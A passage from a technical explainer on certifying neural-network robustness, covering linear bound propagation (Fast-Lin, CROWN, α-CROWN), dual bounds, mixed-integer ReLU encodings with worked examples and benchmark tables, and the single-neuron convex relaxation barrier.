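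Deeper networks take more work, because each layer's triangles depend on l and u for the neurons in that layer. The most accurate way to find these bounds from triangles is to solve two linear programs for each neuron over all the earlier layers, one to minimise its input and one to maximise it. The first hidden layer needs no solver, since interval arithmetic is exact there. A network with 5,000 neurons in its later layers may need 10,000 linear programs for each image, many of them with thousands of variables, before the verifier can bound the margin. Weng and colleagues, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, found this full procedure infeasible on every network they tried with 1,024 or more neurons per layer.

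### Linear bound propagation

Weng and colleagues' own method, Fast-Lin, needs no solver. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, generalised it in a method called CROWN. DeepPoly, from the group behind DeepZ, works in nearly the same way. Instead of the whole triangle, these methods keep one line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. They compute a lower bound on the margin as follows:

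1. Find l and u for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, by applying the steps below to the neuron's input instead of the margin.
2. Write the margin as a linear expression in the outputs of the last hidden layer.
3. Check the sign of each output's coefficient. If it is positive, replace the output with its lower line, and if it is negative, with its upper line. For a stable neuron, substitute z or 0, which is exact.
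4. Write each z in terms of the outputs of the layer before, collect the terms, and repeat step 3 until only the inputs remain.
5. The result has the form c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + d. Its minimum over an L∞ ball is its value at the centre minus ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

The formula in step 5 moves each input to whichever end of its range lowers the expression. Other perturbation sets have similar formulas. For a ball defined by Euclidean distance (an L2 ball), the square root of c₁² + c₂² + … replaces the sum of absolute values.

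In the running example, both neurons have a coefficient of −1 in the margin, so the bound uses the upper line for each. The margin is therefore at least 0.75 − x₁, which has a minimum of −0.25. The linear program gave the same bound because only the upper sides of the triangles mattered.

When the coefficients have mixed signs, the bound uses both upper and lower lines. Suppose a neuron in a second hidden layer had the input h₁ − h₂. For an upper bound on this input, the rule in step 3 is reversed, so h₁ gets its upper line and h₂ its lower line. Fast-Lin uses the same pair of parallel lines as Neurify, and the lower one for h₂ is ½(x₁ − x₂). After substitution, x₁ cancels and leaves x₂ + 1, which is at most 2, the true maximum.

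Working backwards also lets terms cancel before they are approximated. Neurify could only bound ReLU(h₁ + 3) − ReLU(h₁ + 2) by [0, 2], because it had already replaced h₁ with two different expressions. In a backward pass, the two always-active neurons become h₁ + 3 and h₁ + 2, so h₁ cancels and leaves the correct value, 1.

Step 1 takes most of the time. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues put the total on the order of m²n³ operations, because every layer requires its own backward pass through all the layers before it. An ordinary forward pass takes about mn² operations. Linear bound propagation therefore takes much more computation than interval arithmetic, but the amount is still polynomial and far less than solving linear programs requires.

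Weng and colleagues measured the difference on digit classifiers. The table gives averages over 100 images. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method could prove that the network would not switch the image to a randomly chosen other class. No formula gives this radius because l and u change with ε, so the methods find it by binary search.

| Layers, with 1,024 neurons each | Radius, Fast-Lin | Radius, linear programming | Smallest change found by an attack | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, linear programming |
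|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 | 1.12 s | 52.7 s |
| 4 | 0.0082 | too slow | 0.130 | 2.25 s | too slow |

The linear-programming columns show results for a variant that needs less computation than the full procedure. Compared with this variant, Fast-Lin's certified radius was about 9% smaller, and it ran 47 to 133 times faster. For L2 balls the reduction was sometimes larger, up to about a third on very small networks.

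In the attack column, the change needed was about four times as large as the certified radius with two layers and nearly sixteen times as large with four. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so these figures alone don't show how much of the gap is due to loose bounds. But on a three-layer network with only 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues could also compute the exact smallest successful change, which averaged 0.0682. The full linear-programming procedure certified 0.0246, and Fast-Lin certified 0.0229. Almost all of the loss came from the triangles rather than Fast-Lin's shortcut, so solving the full linear program would have gained little.

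### Choosing the lower slope

The upper side of the triangle is a single line, but the lower side has a corner at the origin, so a method that keeps only one lower line has to choose which line to use. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

Fast-Lin sets α to u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN and DeepPoly instead set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. For example, if l = −3 and u = 1, the area is 2 with α = 0, 3 with Fast-Lin's α = ¼, and 6 with α = 1, so they use 0. When u is larger than |l|, they use 1.

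On a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, this rule increased the average certified radius by 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the gain was 26%. Running times roughly doubled, to 3.6 and 16.7 seconds per image on one processor core.

A small area at one neuron does not guarantee a good bound on the margin, however. Take the expression

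ReLU(z) − ½ReLU(z + 2) + 1, with z in [−2, 2]

The input of the second ReLU is never negative, so the expression simplifies to ReLU(z) − ½z, which equals ½|z| and has a minimum of 0. With a lower line of slope α for the first ReLU, the bound becomes (α − ½)z, whose minimum over the range is −2|α − ½|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give −1, while slope ½ gives 0, the true minimum. Because u = |l|, the area between the lines is 4 for every slope, so the area rule does not favor slope ½ over the others.

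A poor slope can give a looser bound than plain intervals. For the input h₁ − h₂ from the earlier example, plain intervals and slope ½ both give the correct upper bound of 2. With slope 1, the bound is −½x₁ + 1½x₂ + 1, which reaches 3.

The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output, so a verifier can treat the slopes as variables and search for good ones. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses this method, called α-CROWN. Software can differentiate the final bound with respect to all the slopes, just as it differentiates a training loss. The verifier then raises the bound by gradient ascent, keeping every slope between 0 and 1.

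In the example, suppose the search starts at α = 0.8. The bound is the minimum of 0.3z, which is −0.6 at z = −2. Raising α would lower the bound at a rate of 2, so the search reduces α. A step to 0.6 improves the bound to −0.2. Another step of the same size would go past the optimum to 0.4, where the bound is again −0.2, so the step size has to shrink as the search proceeds. Every slope the search tries gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a bound above zero.

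This does not improve the bound in the running example, because its margin uses only upper lines. In deeper networks, the slopes also affect l and u in later layers. α,β-CROWN therefore optimises the intermediate and final bounds together, according to its team's description in Ladner and colleagues' competition report.

### The dual view

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) derives almost the same calculation from linear programming theory. The goal was to train classifiers on a worst-case bound, so the bound had to be fast enough to recompute throughout training.

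Every linear program has a dual, a second program that searches for the best proof of a bound on the original one. The proof is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint, and multipliers for inequalities must not be negative. One multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds up the results. If the unwanted variables cancel, the sum is a bound. In the running example, a multiplier of 1 for each of these constraints is enough:

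h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1
h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1
x₁ ≤ 1

The inequalities add up to h₁ + h₂ + x₁ ≤ x₁ + 3, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 3 and the margin is at least −0.25. Anyone can check this by addition, without knowing how the multipliers were found.

Multipliers that meet these conditions form a feasible point of the dual. Each feasible point gives a valid bound, and the best one gives the optimum of the original program. A search over multipliers can therefore stop early and still return a valid bound, although it may be loose. If a solver instead minimises the margin over the inputs and neuron values, stopping early may leave it with a value above the program's minimum, which can't be used as a lower bound.

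Feasible multipliers are easy to construct in a layered network. Those for one layer follow from those of the next through multiplication by the transposed weight matrix, much as gradients do in training. At an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient, the two lower sides of the triangle share the multiplier. Giving a fraction α to h ≥ z and the remaining 1 − α to h ≥ 0 yields h ≥ αz. The free slope in CROWN is therefore a dual variable, and every value from 0 to 1 is feasible. Wong and Kolter fixed it at u/(u − l), which makes their layer-by-layer procedure identical to Fast-Lin's, as Weng and colleagues noticed. The two groups justified the choice differently.

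Duality also shows that, for fixed l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with all its triangles. Gradient ascent may not reach this optimum, but α-CROWN also tightens l and u as it runs, so it can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the original values. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe bounds with optimised slopes as "competitive with LP relaxations".

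### Other activation functions and architectures

The backward pass works for any nonlinear function, not only the ReLU, given a line above and a line below the function over the range of its input. Zhang and colleagues derived such lines for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the arctangent, which are all S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones.

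For S-shaped activation functions such as tanh, the bounding lines depend on the input range. If the whole range is positive, a tangent lies above the curve and the straight line between the endpoints lies below it. If the whole range is negative, the tangent lies below and the line between the endpoints lies above. If the range contains zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at a positive point, which the verifier finds by binary search. If that point would lie beyond the right endpoint, the verifier uses the line between the endpoints instead. The lower line mirrors this construction. For tanh on [−1, 1], the upper line touches the curve near 0.46, and the two lines are parallel and only about 0.11 apart. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, bounding these functions took about 20% longer than bounding ReLUs.

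Parabolas can also replace some of the lines. In tests on small two-layer networks, this gave some of the largest certified radii, but the last step then requires an iterative search instead of a formula.

Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, can be written using ReLUs because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). One can also bound it directly. Any of the numbers is a lower bound on the maximum, and the largest of their upper bounds is a constant upper bound.

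Attention, the operation by which a Transformer decides how much weight to give each part of its input, is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and expanding the product gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

An upper bound follows in the same way. The error can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. For example, when x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the lower bound −x − y − 1 equals −3 at x = y = 1, where the true product is 1. Attention also contains exponentials and division by a positive sum. Both are convex, so a tangent bounds each from below and a line between the endpoints bounds it from above.

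Deriving a backward pass by hand for each new architecture would be laborious. Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated the work in a library called auto_LiRPA. The library treats a network as a computational graph, in which each node is one operation with its own rule for linear bounds, and combines the rules in the graph's order. Where two paths meet, as in networks with skip connections, it adds their coefficients. Xu and colleagues used the library on DenseNet and ResNeXt, which are image networks with many skip connections, and on Transformers, none of which earlier tools of this kind supported. The library can also handle changes to quantities other than the inputs, and Xu and colleagues used it to bound the effect of changes to the weights.

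A method can support an architecture and still give loose bounds for it. Each additional nonlinear operation adds error, and multiplying two quantities with wide ranges adds a particularly large error.

### Why the method suits graphics processors

The backward pass is well suited to a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast when it can apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. The coefficients for all the neurons in a layer form a matrix, so a single matrix multiplication carries them back through an affine layer. The choice between upper and lower lines is a separate sign check for each entry. The GPU can also process several images, or several cases of a split problem, together. General linear-programming solvers are harder to run on a GPU because many of their steps depend on the previous step's result.

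Tighter bounds require more memory. To express the inputs of 10,000 neurons in terms of 10,000 earlier ones, a verifier needs 100 million coefficients, or about 400 megabytes at 32-bit precision, for each case it processes in parallel.

The original CROWN took about a minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. *Fast and Complete* moved linear bound propagation to parallel hardware and used it, with optimised slopes, to bound the cases in a branch-and-bound search. The resulting verifier was up to five times as fast as the best earlier ones.

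## How does mixed-integer programming give an exact answer?

The triangle around an unstable ReLU contains points that the ReLU can never produce, so a linear program may find a margin below the true minimum. A mixed-integer program (MIP) also has linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. Giving each unstable neuron one variable that must be 0 or 1 excludes all the points its ReLU can't produce, so the smallest margin that satisfies the constraints is the true minimum.

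### Four inequalities for one ReLU

Consider again a ReLU with output h, whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. Let a be a variable that must be 0 or 1. The encoding is:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

To see that this is exact, try both values of a.

- If a = 0, then h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is never below l. This is the flat piece of the graph.
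- If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The remaining inequality, h ≤ u, always holds. This is the rising piece.

At z = 0, either value of a works, and both give h = 0.

Now let a be any number from 0 to 1. For a given z, h can be at most the smaller of u·a and z − l(1 − a). Raising a increases the first expression and decreases the second, so h can be largest where they are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). The limit on h there is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. Relaxing the encoding therefore gives exactly the linear program with triangles, a well-known fact that Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, prove in this way. (A tighter relaxation is possible if one also uses the ranges of the separate inputs that add up to z, as *Strong mixed-integer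 programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) shows.)

### Solving the running example

General-purpose MIP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first solves the relaxed program. If a variable that should be 0 or 1 comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into two cases, with the variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and solves the relaxed program for each. It keeps the best solution found so far in which all these variables are 0 or 1, and drops any case whose relaxed bound is no better.

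In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, and the margin is smallest when h₁ + h₂ is largest. The relaxed program gives a maximum of 3, for example at the input (1, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = ¾ and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. Fixing a₁ = 0 lowers the maximum to 2, at (1, −1). The network attains this value, since a₂ = 1 there. Fixing a₁ = 1 leaves the maximum at 3, now at (1, 1) with a₂ = ½, so the solver splits on a₂ as well. Both values of a₂ then give a maximum of 2.

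No open case can exceed 2, so the largest sum is 2 and the smallest margin is 2.75 − 2 = 0.75. The solver proves this minimum by solving five linear programs, and it also returns an input that attains it. To prove only robustness, it could stop as soon as every open case had a bound below 2.75.

### Why loose bounds slow the solver down

The encoding remains exact if the bounds l and u are wider than necessary, but its relaxation gets looser. With −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the relaxed limit on each neuron becomes h ≤ (z + 10)/2, so the sum can reach x₁ + 10, which is 11 at the right-hand edge of the square. The margin bound then falls from −0.25 to −8.25.

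| Fixed variables | Largest h₁ + h₂ with bounds ±2 | Largest h₁ + h₂ with bounds ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 11 |
| a₁ = 0 | 2 | 6 |
| a₁ = 1 | 3 | 7 |
| a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 | not needed | 0 |
| a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 | not needed | 2 |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 | 2 | 2 |

The final answer is the same, but the solver now has to solve all seven programs unless it tightens the bounds itself. When z = 0, a relaxed neuron can output 1 with the tight bounds and 5 with the loose ones, although its real output is 0. One neuron with such loose bounds is enough to stop the solver from dropping a case. In a network with a hundred unstable neurons, the solver may then have to fix nearly all of them before it can drop a case, and the number of cases doubles with each additional neuron.

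Loose bounds also add binary variables. A neuron whose input always lies between 0.5 and 3 is always active and needs no binary variable, but it gets one if the computed range is [−1, 4], because that range includes inputs that would make it inactive.

Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they invalidate the proof. With u = 0.5 for both neurons, the constraints would exclude every input where x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, and the solver would report a smallest margin of 1.75 instead of 0.75.

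### The first MIP verifiers

Optimisation specialists call this kind of encoding a big-M formulation, where M is a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), it is still the most widely used formulation for ReLUs.

Several groups applied it to neural networks in 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, asked whether a network can produce any output in a given set. They proved that it can if and only if the constraints have a solution, so the solver only has to check whether one exists, without minimising anything. Their M was a "sufficiently large" constant. They tested the method on a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, with four inputs and three hidden layers of 16 neurons. For a small range of states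 with the pole leaning 4 to 5 degrees to the right, they proved that the network always rated a push to the right at least 100 points above a push to the left. They also added small tolerance terms to allow for the solver's rounding errors.

In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) used interval arithmetic to calculate a separate M for each neuron, because a large M weakens the relaxation. They also left out the variables of neurons that the intervals showed to be stable. Together with other shortcuts, these changes made solving about a hundred times faster than with a plain encoding.

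Like Lomuscio and Maganti, they used −M and M in place of l and u. This makes no difference in the running example, where l = −u, but it loosens the relaxation when the range isn't symmetric about zero. If l = −3 and u = 1, M has to be 3, and the relaxed region has an area of 3.5, compared with 1.5 for the triangle. At z = 1, the relaxed region allows an output of 2, while the triangle allows only the correct value, 1. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) kept separate lower and upper bounds.

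### Tightening the bounds before solving

Tjeng and colleagues used separate bounds too, and made two further changes.

They computed the bounds only over the perturbation set of the image in question. Earlier MIP verifiers computed them over all valid inputs, where far more neurons can switch between active and inactive.

They also tightened the bounds progressively. Their verifier first applies interval arithmetic to each neuron. If this shows that the neuron is stable, the verifier moves on, because a tighter range would not change the encoding. For example, if intervals give [−5, −0.1], the neuron is always inactive, so the verifier does not need to find out that the true range is [−3, −1]. For the remaining neurons, it solves linear programs to maximise and minimise each one's input.

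Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each change by removing the changes one at a time. They used a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. The table gives averages per image, and a "case" is one linear program in the branch-and-bound search.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MIP | Total time | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 |
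| Linear programs for all neurons at once, without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds over all valid images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 |
| −M and M instead of l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The complete verifier spends almost all its time computing bounds. For more than 95% of the images, the bounds were tight enough for the solver to finish without fixing any variable. Bounds computed over all valid images can be reused, so they take less time per image, not counting an hour of initial work that the table leaves out. However, solving then takes about 700 times longer. Symmetric bounds slow down both stages, because the linear programs that compute bounds for later layers include the weaker relaxations of earlier layers.

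These figures suggest that the new verifier was at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's and about a thousand times faster than the other early ones. But the comparison is indirect, because none of the earlier programs was public and Tjeng and colleagues had to imitate them by switching off parts of their own verifier.

### Exact robustness for a whole test set

With this verifier, Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1 for the first time. Adversarial error is the share of test images for which some allowed change leads to a wrong answer, including images the network already gets wrong. For the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, it was 4.38%. Previously, it was only known to lie between 4.11%, the lower bound from a gradient attack, and 5.82%, the upper bound from the best certificates. The verifier settled all 10,000 test images in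 about ten hours on eight processor cores.

They also tested a residual network, a type with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 photographs. It had 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any complete verifier had handled before, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The adversarial error at ε = 8/255 was between 77.29% and 77.60%. The result shows that a MIP can handle a large network, but this network's error on unaltered images was already 72.93%, and an accurate one might be harder to verify.

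Network size was again a worse guide to verification time than the number of unstable neurons:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Rival classes excluded early | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 s |
| Digits, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | none | 312 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 s |
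| Photographs, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 of 9 | 15 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took longer than the one with 107,496. The number of unstable neurons only partly explains the solve times, because the residual network had by far the most and was still fast. The solver needed no branching for at least half of that network's images. Unstable neurons add little solving time when the relaxation is enough to determine whether the network is robust at an input. Excluding rival classes before solving also helps, and the verifier could exclude none for the slowest network.

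That network also shows how a time limit can make an exact method weaker than an approximate one. With 20 minutes per image, the MIP verifier left 16.45% of the test images undecided. An earlier incomplete verifier, designed for this network's training method, had proven 372 of these undecided images robust. Many of the network's weights were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% of those in the second to exactly zero. The ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of undecided images dropped to 3.23%. The pruned network is a different function, so its certificates do not apply to the original.

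The results also depend on the solver. Most of these experiments used Gurobi, a commercial program, which took 3.5 seconds per image on the small convolutional network. The free solver Cbc took 18.9 seconds and could only narrow the adversarial error to between 4.30% and 4.82%. GLPK, another free solver, took 35.8 seconds and timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Max pooling and several rivals at once

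A max-pooling unit computes y = max(x₁, …, x_m), where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Tjeng and colleagues give each number its own 0–1 variable aᵢ and require that exactly one of them equals 1:

y ≥ xᵢ for every i
y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(U₋ᵢ − lᵢ) for every i
a₁ + … + a_m = 1

Here U₋ᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other numbers. If aᵢ = 1, the two inequalities for i give y = xᵢ, and since y is at least as large as every other number, xᵢ must be the maximum. If aᵢ = 0, the upper limit on y becomes xᵢ − lᵢ + U₋ᵢ, which is at least U₋ᵢ, so it never rules out a maximum attained by another number.

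A number that can never be the largest needs no variable. Suppose x₁ lies in [0, 3], x₂ in [1, 2] and x₃ in [−1, 0.5]. Since x₂ is at least 1 and x₃ is at most 0.5, the verifier can leave out x₃. The limits for x₁ and x₂ are then y ≤ x₁ + 2(1 − a₁) and y ≤ x₂ + 2(1 − a₂).

Cheng and colleagues instead built the maximum of four numbers from comparisons of two at a time.

The same encoding lets one program cover every rival class. The verifier searches for an allowed input at which the correct class scores less than the maximum of the rivals' scores, and if no such input exists, the network is robust. If the upper bound on a rival's score is below the lower bound on some other class's score, that rival can never have the highest score, so the verifier excludes it early.

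### The nearest adversarial example

A MIP solver can also find the smallest change that alters the decision, without the repeated queries at different radii that Katz and colleagues used. It minimises the distance between the original input x and a changed input x′, under the constraint that the network misclassifies x′.

To minimise the L∞ distance, the largest change in any coordinate, one adds a variable t with the constraints

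t ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and t ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every coordinate j

and minimises t. For the L1 distance, which is the sum of all the changes, each coordinate gets its own tⱼ, and the solver minimises their sum. Neither distance needs any more 0–1 variables. The Euclidean distance (L2) requires a solver that accepts a quadratic objective, because the quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared changes.

In the running example, the decision is at risk once h₁ + h₂ reaches 2.75. The answer is 1.375 for all three distances, because the input (1.375, 0) is that far from the origin under each of them. This matches the threshold found by hand in the first section.

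The drawback is that l and u must hold for every input the solver may consider. Searching the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] requires bounds of ±4 instead of ±2 for each neuron in the example. A query with a fixed small radius can use much tighter bounds.

On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found the exact L∞ distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex had in earlier published tests.

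Cheng and colleagues searched over all inputs that the network assigns to a class with high confidence, rather than starting from one image, and asked how small a change could make the network lose that confidence. Confidence depends on the softmax function, which is not linear because it uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. But one class's probability is at least α times another's exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α, so the program can use this linear condition and leave the softmax out.

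### Small MIPs inside a larger proof

A MIP for a whole network may take too long to solve, but one for just the first few layers is often manageable. The verifier RefineZono (Singh et al., *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*) uses these smaller MIPs to tighten DeepZ's zonotope bounds.

The procedure works layer by layer. DeepZ first computes the range of each neuron's input. In the early layers, a solver then tries to narrow that range with a MIP that covers only the network up to that neuron. In deeper layers, it uses linear programs with the triangle relaxation instead, and the last layers may not be refined. Each narrower range also improves the bounds in later layers.

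In the small example that DeepZ alone could not certify, the mixed-integer programs raised the lower bounds in the second hidden layer from 0.5 to 1 and from −1.5 to −1.

The solver can stop early because, when a MIP maximises a neuron's input, the largest relaxed bound among the open cases is always a valid upper bound. This bound only gets tighter as the search continues. RefineZono can therefore stop each MIP after about a second and use the bound it has by then. It first refines neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights, since errors there affect later layers most.

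Singh and colleagues also used RefineZono as a complete verifier, solving one final MIP for each image that DeepZ could not settle. On a network with three layers of 50 neurons, it took 28 seconds per image. The same MIP took 123 seconds with interval bounds and 35 seconds with bounds from linear programs, and all three versions proved the same 85% of the images robust. Zonotopes gave tighter bounds than intervals and took less time than linear programs.

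For larger networks, RefineZono could prove robustness but wasn't guaranteed to reach an answer. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each method proved robust, along with the average time.

| Digit classifier | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 neurons, ε = 0.02 | 31% (0.6 s) | 47% (0.2 s) | 67% (194 s) |
| 9 layers of 200 neurons, ε = 0.015 | 12% (3.7 s) | 30% (0.9 s) | 38% (826 s) |
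| Convolutional, 34,688 neurons, ε = 0.2 | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) | 80% (193 s) |

RefineZono proved more images robust than DeepPoly on six of ten networks and the same number on the other four. The gain was large on some networks without robust training. But RefineZono averaged more than three minutes per image on every network, while DeepZ and DeepPoly took about a minute or less on all but the largest.

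### Partial MIPs and current tools

Liao and colleagues revisited this idea in 2025. They also bound every neuron in turn with a small MIP, but theirs extends back to the input and keeps only a few of the 0–1 variables. It uses the triangle relaxation for the other unstable neurons. If a MIP keeps K of the 0–1 variables, it has at most 2ᴷ cases, however many neurons the network has.

The K neurons are chosen by solving the relaxed program once and scoring each neuron by the difference between its output in that solution and the output of the real ReLU. Suppose the relaxed program in the running example returns the input (1, 0). Both neurons output 1.5 there instead of 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The score is an upper limit on how much the bound can improve if only that neuron becomes exact, so a neuron with a score of zero is safe to leave relaxed. The actual improvement may be smaller.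 In the example, making one neuron exact leaves the bound on the sum at 3, and only making both exact lowers it to 2.

Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then use partial MIPs only on the images it leaves undecided. One of their test networks had 500 ReLUs in five layers and had not been trained to be easy to verify. Attacks showed that at most 90 of 100 images could be robust. A full MIP proved 40 robust with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, and α,β-CROWN proved the same number with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The combined method left 13 images undecided and took 46 seconds on average. On a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, it reduced the share of undecided images from 20% to 11%, taking 417 seconds on average.

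Partial MIPs are faster but incomplete, because when one fails to prove a property, the property may still hold. The comparison also focuses on networks that are hard for α,β-CROWN. On an easy residual network, α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds, leaving none for the MIPs to resolve.

Among the tools in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN still uses a full MIP for smaller networks. It first computes tight bounds for every neuron with α-CROWN's optimised slopes, then passes the exact encoding to Gurobi. The bound computation does the same job as Tjeng and colleagues' tightening step, but it runs on a graphics processor and doesn't need a linear program for each neuron. Ladner and colleagues list MIP solving and its own branch and bound on a graphics processor among the techniques of vibecheck, which came second. Bright, which came seventh, can pass individual cases from its branch-and-bound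 search to a MIP solver. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, also requires Gurobi, but only to solve linear programs.

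## How tight can a relaxation be without splitting into cases?

A mixed-integer solver gets an exact answer by splitting on unstable neurons. A verifier that never splits must use one convex relaxation of the whole network, and for most fast methods the triangle relaxation of each neuron limits how tight it can be.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, put these methods into one framework. It covers any method that computes a numerical range for each neuron's input and, over that range, replaces the activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. For a ReLU, the tightest such pair forms the triangle. Interval bound propagation, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepZ, DeepPoly, Neurify's linear bounds and Wong and Kolter's dual method all fit this description. None of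 them can give a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles, provided that the program's l and u are also the tightest that triangles can give. The same limit applies to the later α-CROWN.

Salman and colleagues proved that duality does not avoid this limit. Even when it is applied directly to the exact problem, with the true ReLUs as constraints instead of their triangle relaxations, the best bound it gives equals the triangle bound. Their proof also covers sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, as well as max pooling with windows that do not overlap.

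The limit does not apply to verifiers that split into cases, to semidefinite relaxations, or to methods based on Lipschitz constants (bounds on how fast the output can change). It also does not apply to relaxations that cover a ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it.

To find out how much the limit matters, Salman and colleagues computed the triangle bound in full, solving two linear programs for every neuron and image. They solved around 100 million programs, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some of their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The true adversarial error comes from a MIP solver with a one-hour time limit, and the table gives a range if the solver ran out of time.

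| Training | ε | True adversarial error | Upper bound, full triangle program | Upper bound, Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

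For the network trained on attacked images, the full program lowered the bound by almost ten points, but the bound was still at least 27 points too high. No amount of computing time could have closed that gap within the framework. In the last row, by contrast, the full program removed nearly all of the excess. However, that network misclassified 39% of unaltered images, so an accurate bound on its error had little practical value.

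Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest changes an attack could find, using ten images per network. On digit classifiers without certified training, these changes were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. Part of this gap may be due to the attack missing smaller changes, so the comparison with the MIP is better evidence of a barrier.

### Including the neuron's own inputs

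The triangle depends only on z, the number that enters the ReLU, and not on the individual inputs that add up to z. This is why the triangle program could return h₁ = 1.5 at the input (1, 0) in the running example. There z = 1, and the point (1, 1.5) lies on the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so it is a weighted average of those two endpoints. But z = −2 occurs only at the input (−1, −1), and no weighted average of allowed inputs that includes (−1, −1) can have x₁ = 1.

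Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relaxed each neuron as a function of all its inputs at once. Anderson and colleagues had already found a MIP encoding whose relaxation is equally tight, but it needs an extra variable for each neuron. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues described the relaxation without that variable, which makes it usable in a backward pass.

Let the neuron compute h = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b), where each xᵢ has its own range. (In deeper layers, these are the outputs of the layer before.) Write loᵢ for the end of the range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and hiᵢ for the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at lo and all the others are at hi. The smallest convex region containing the neuron's graph then has the usual lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and these upper sides:

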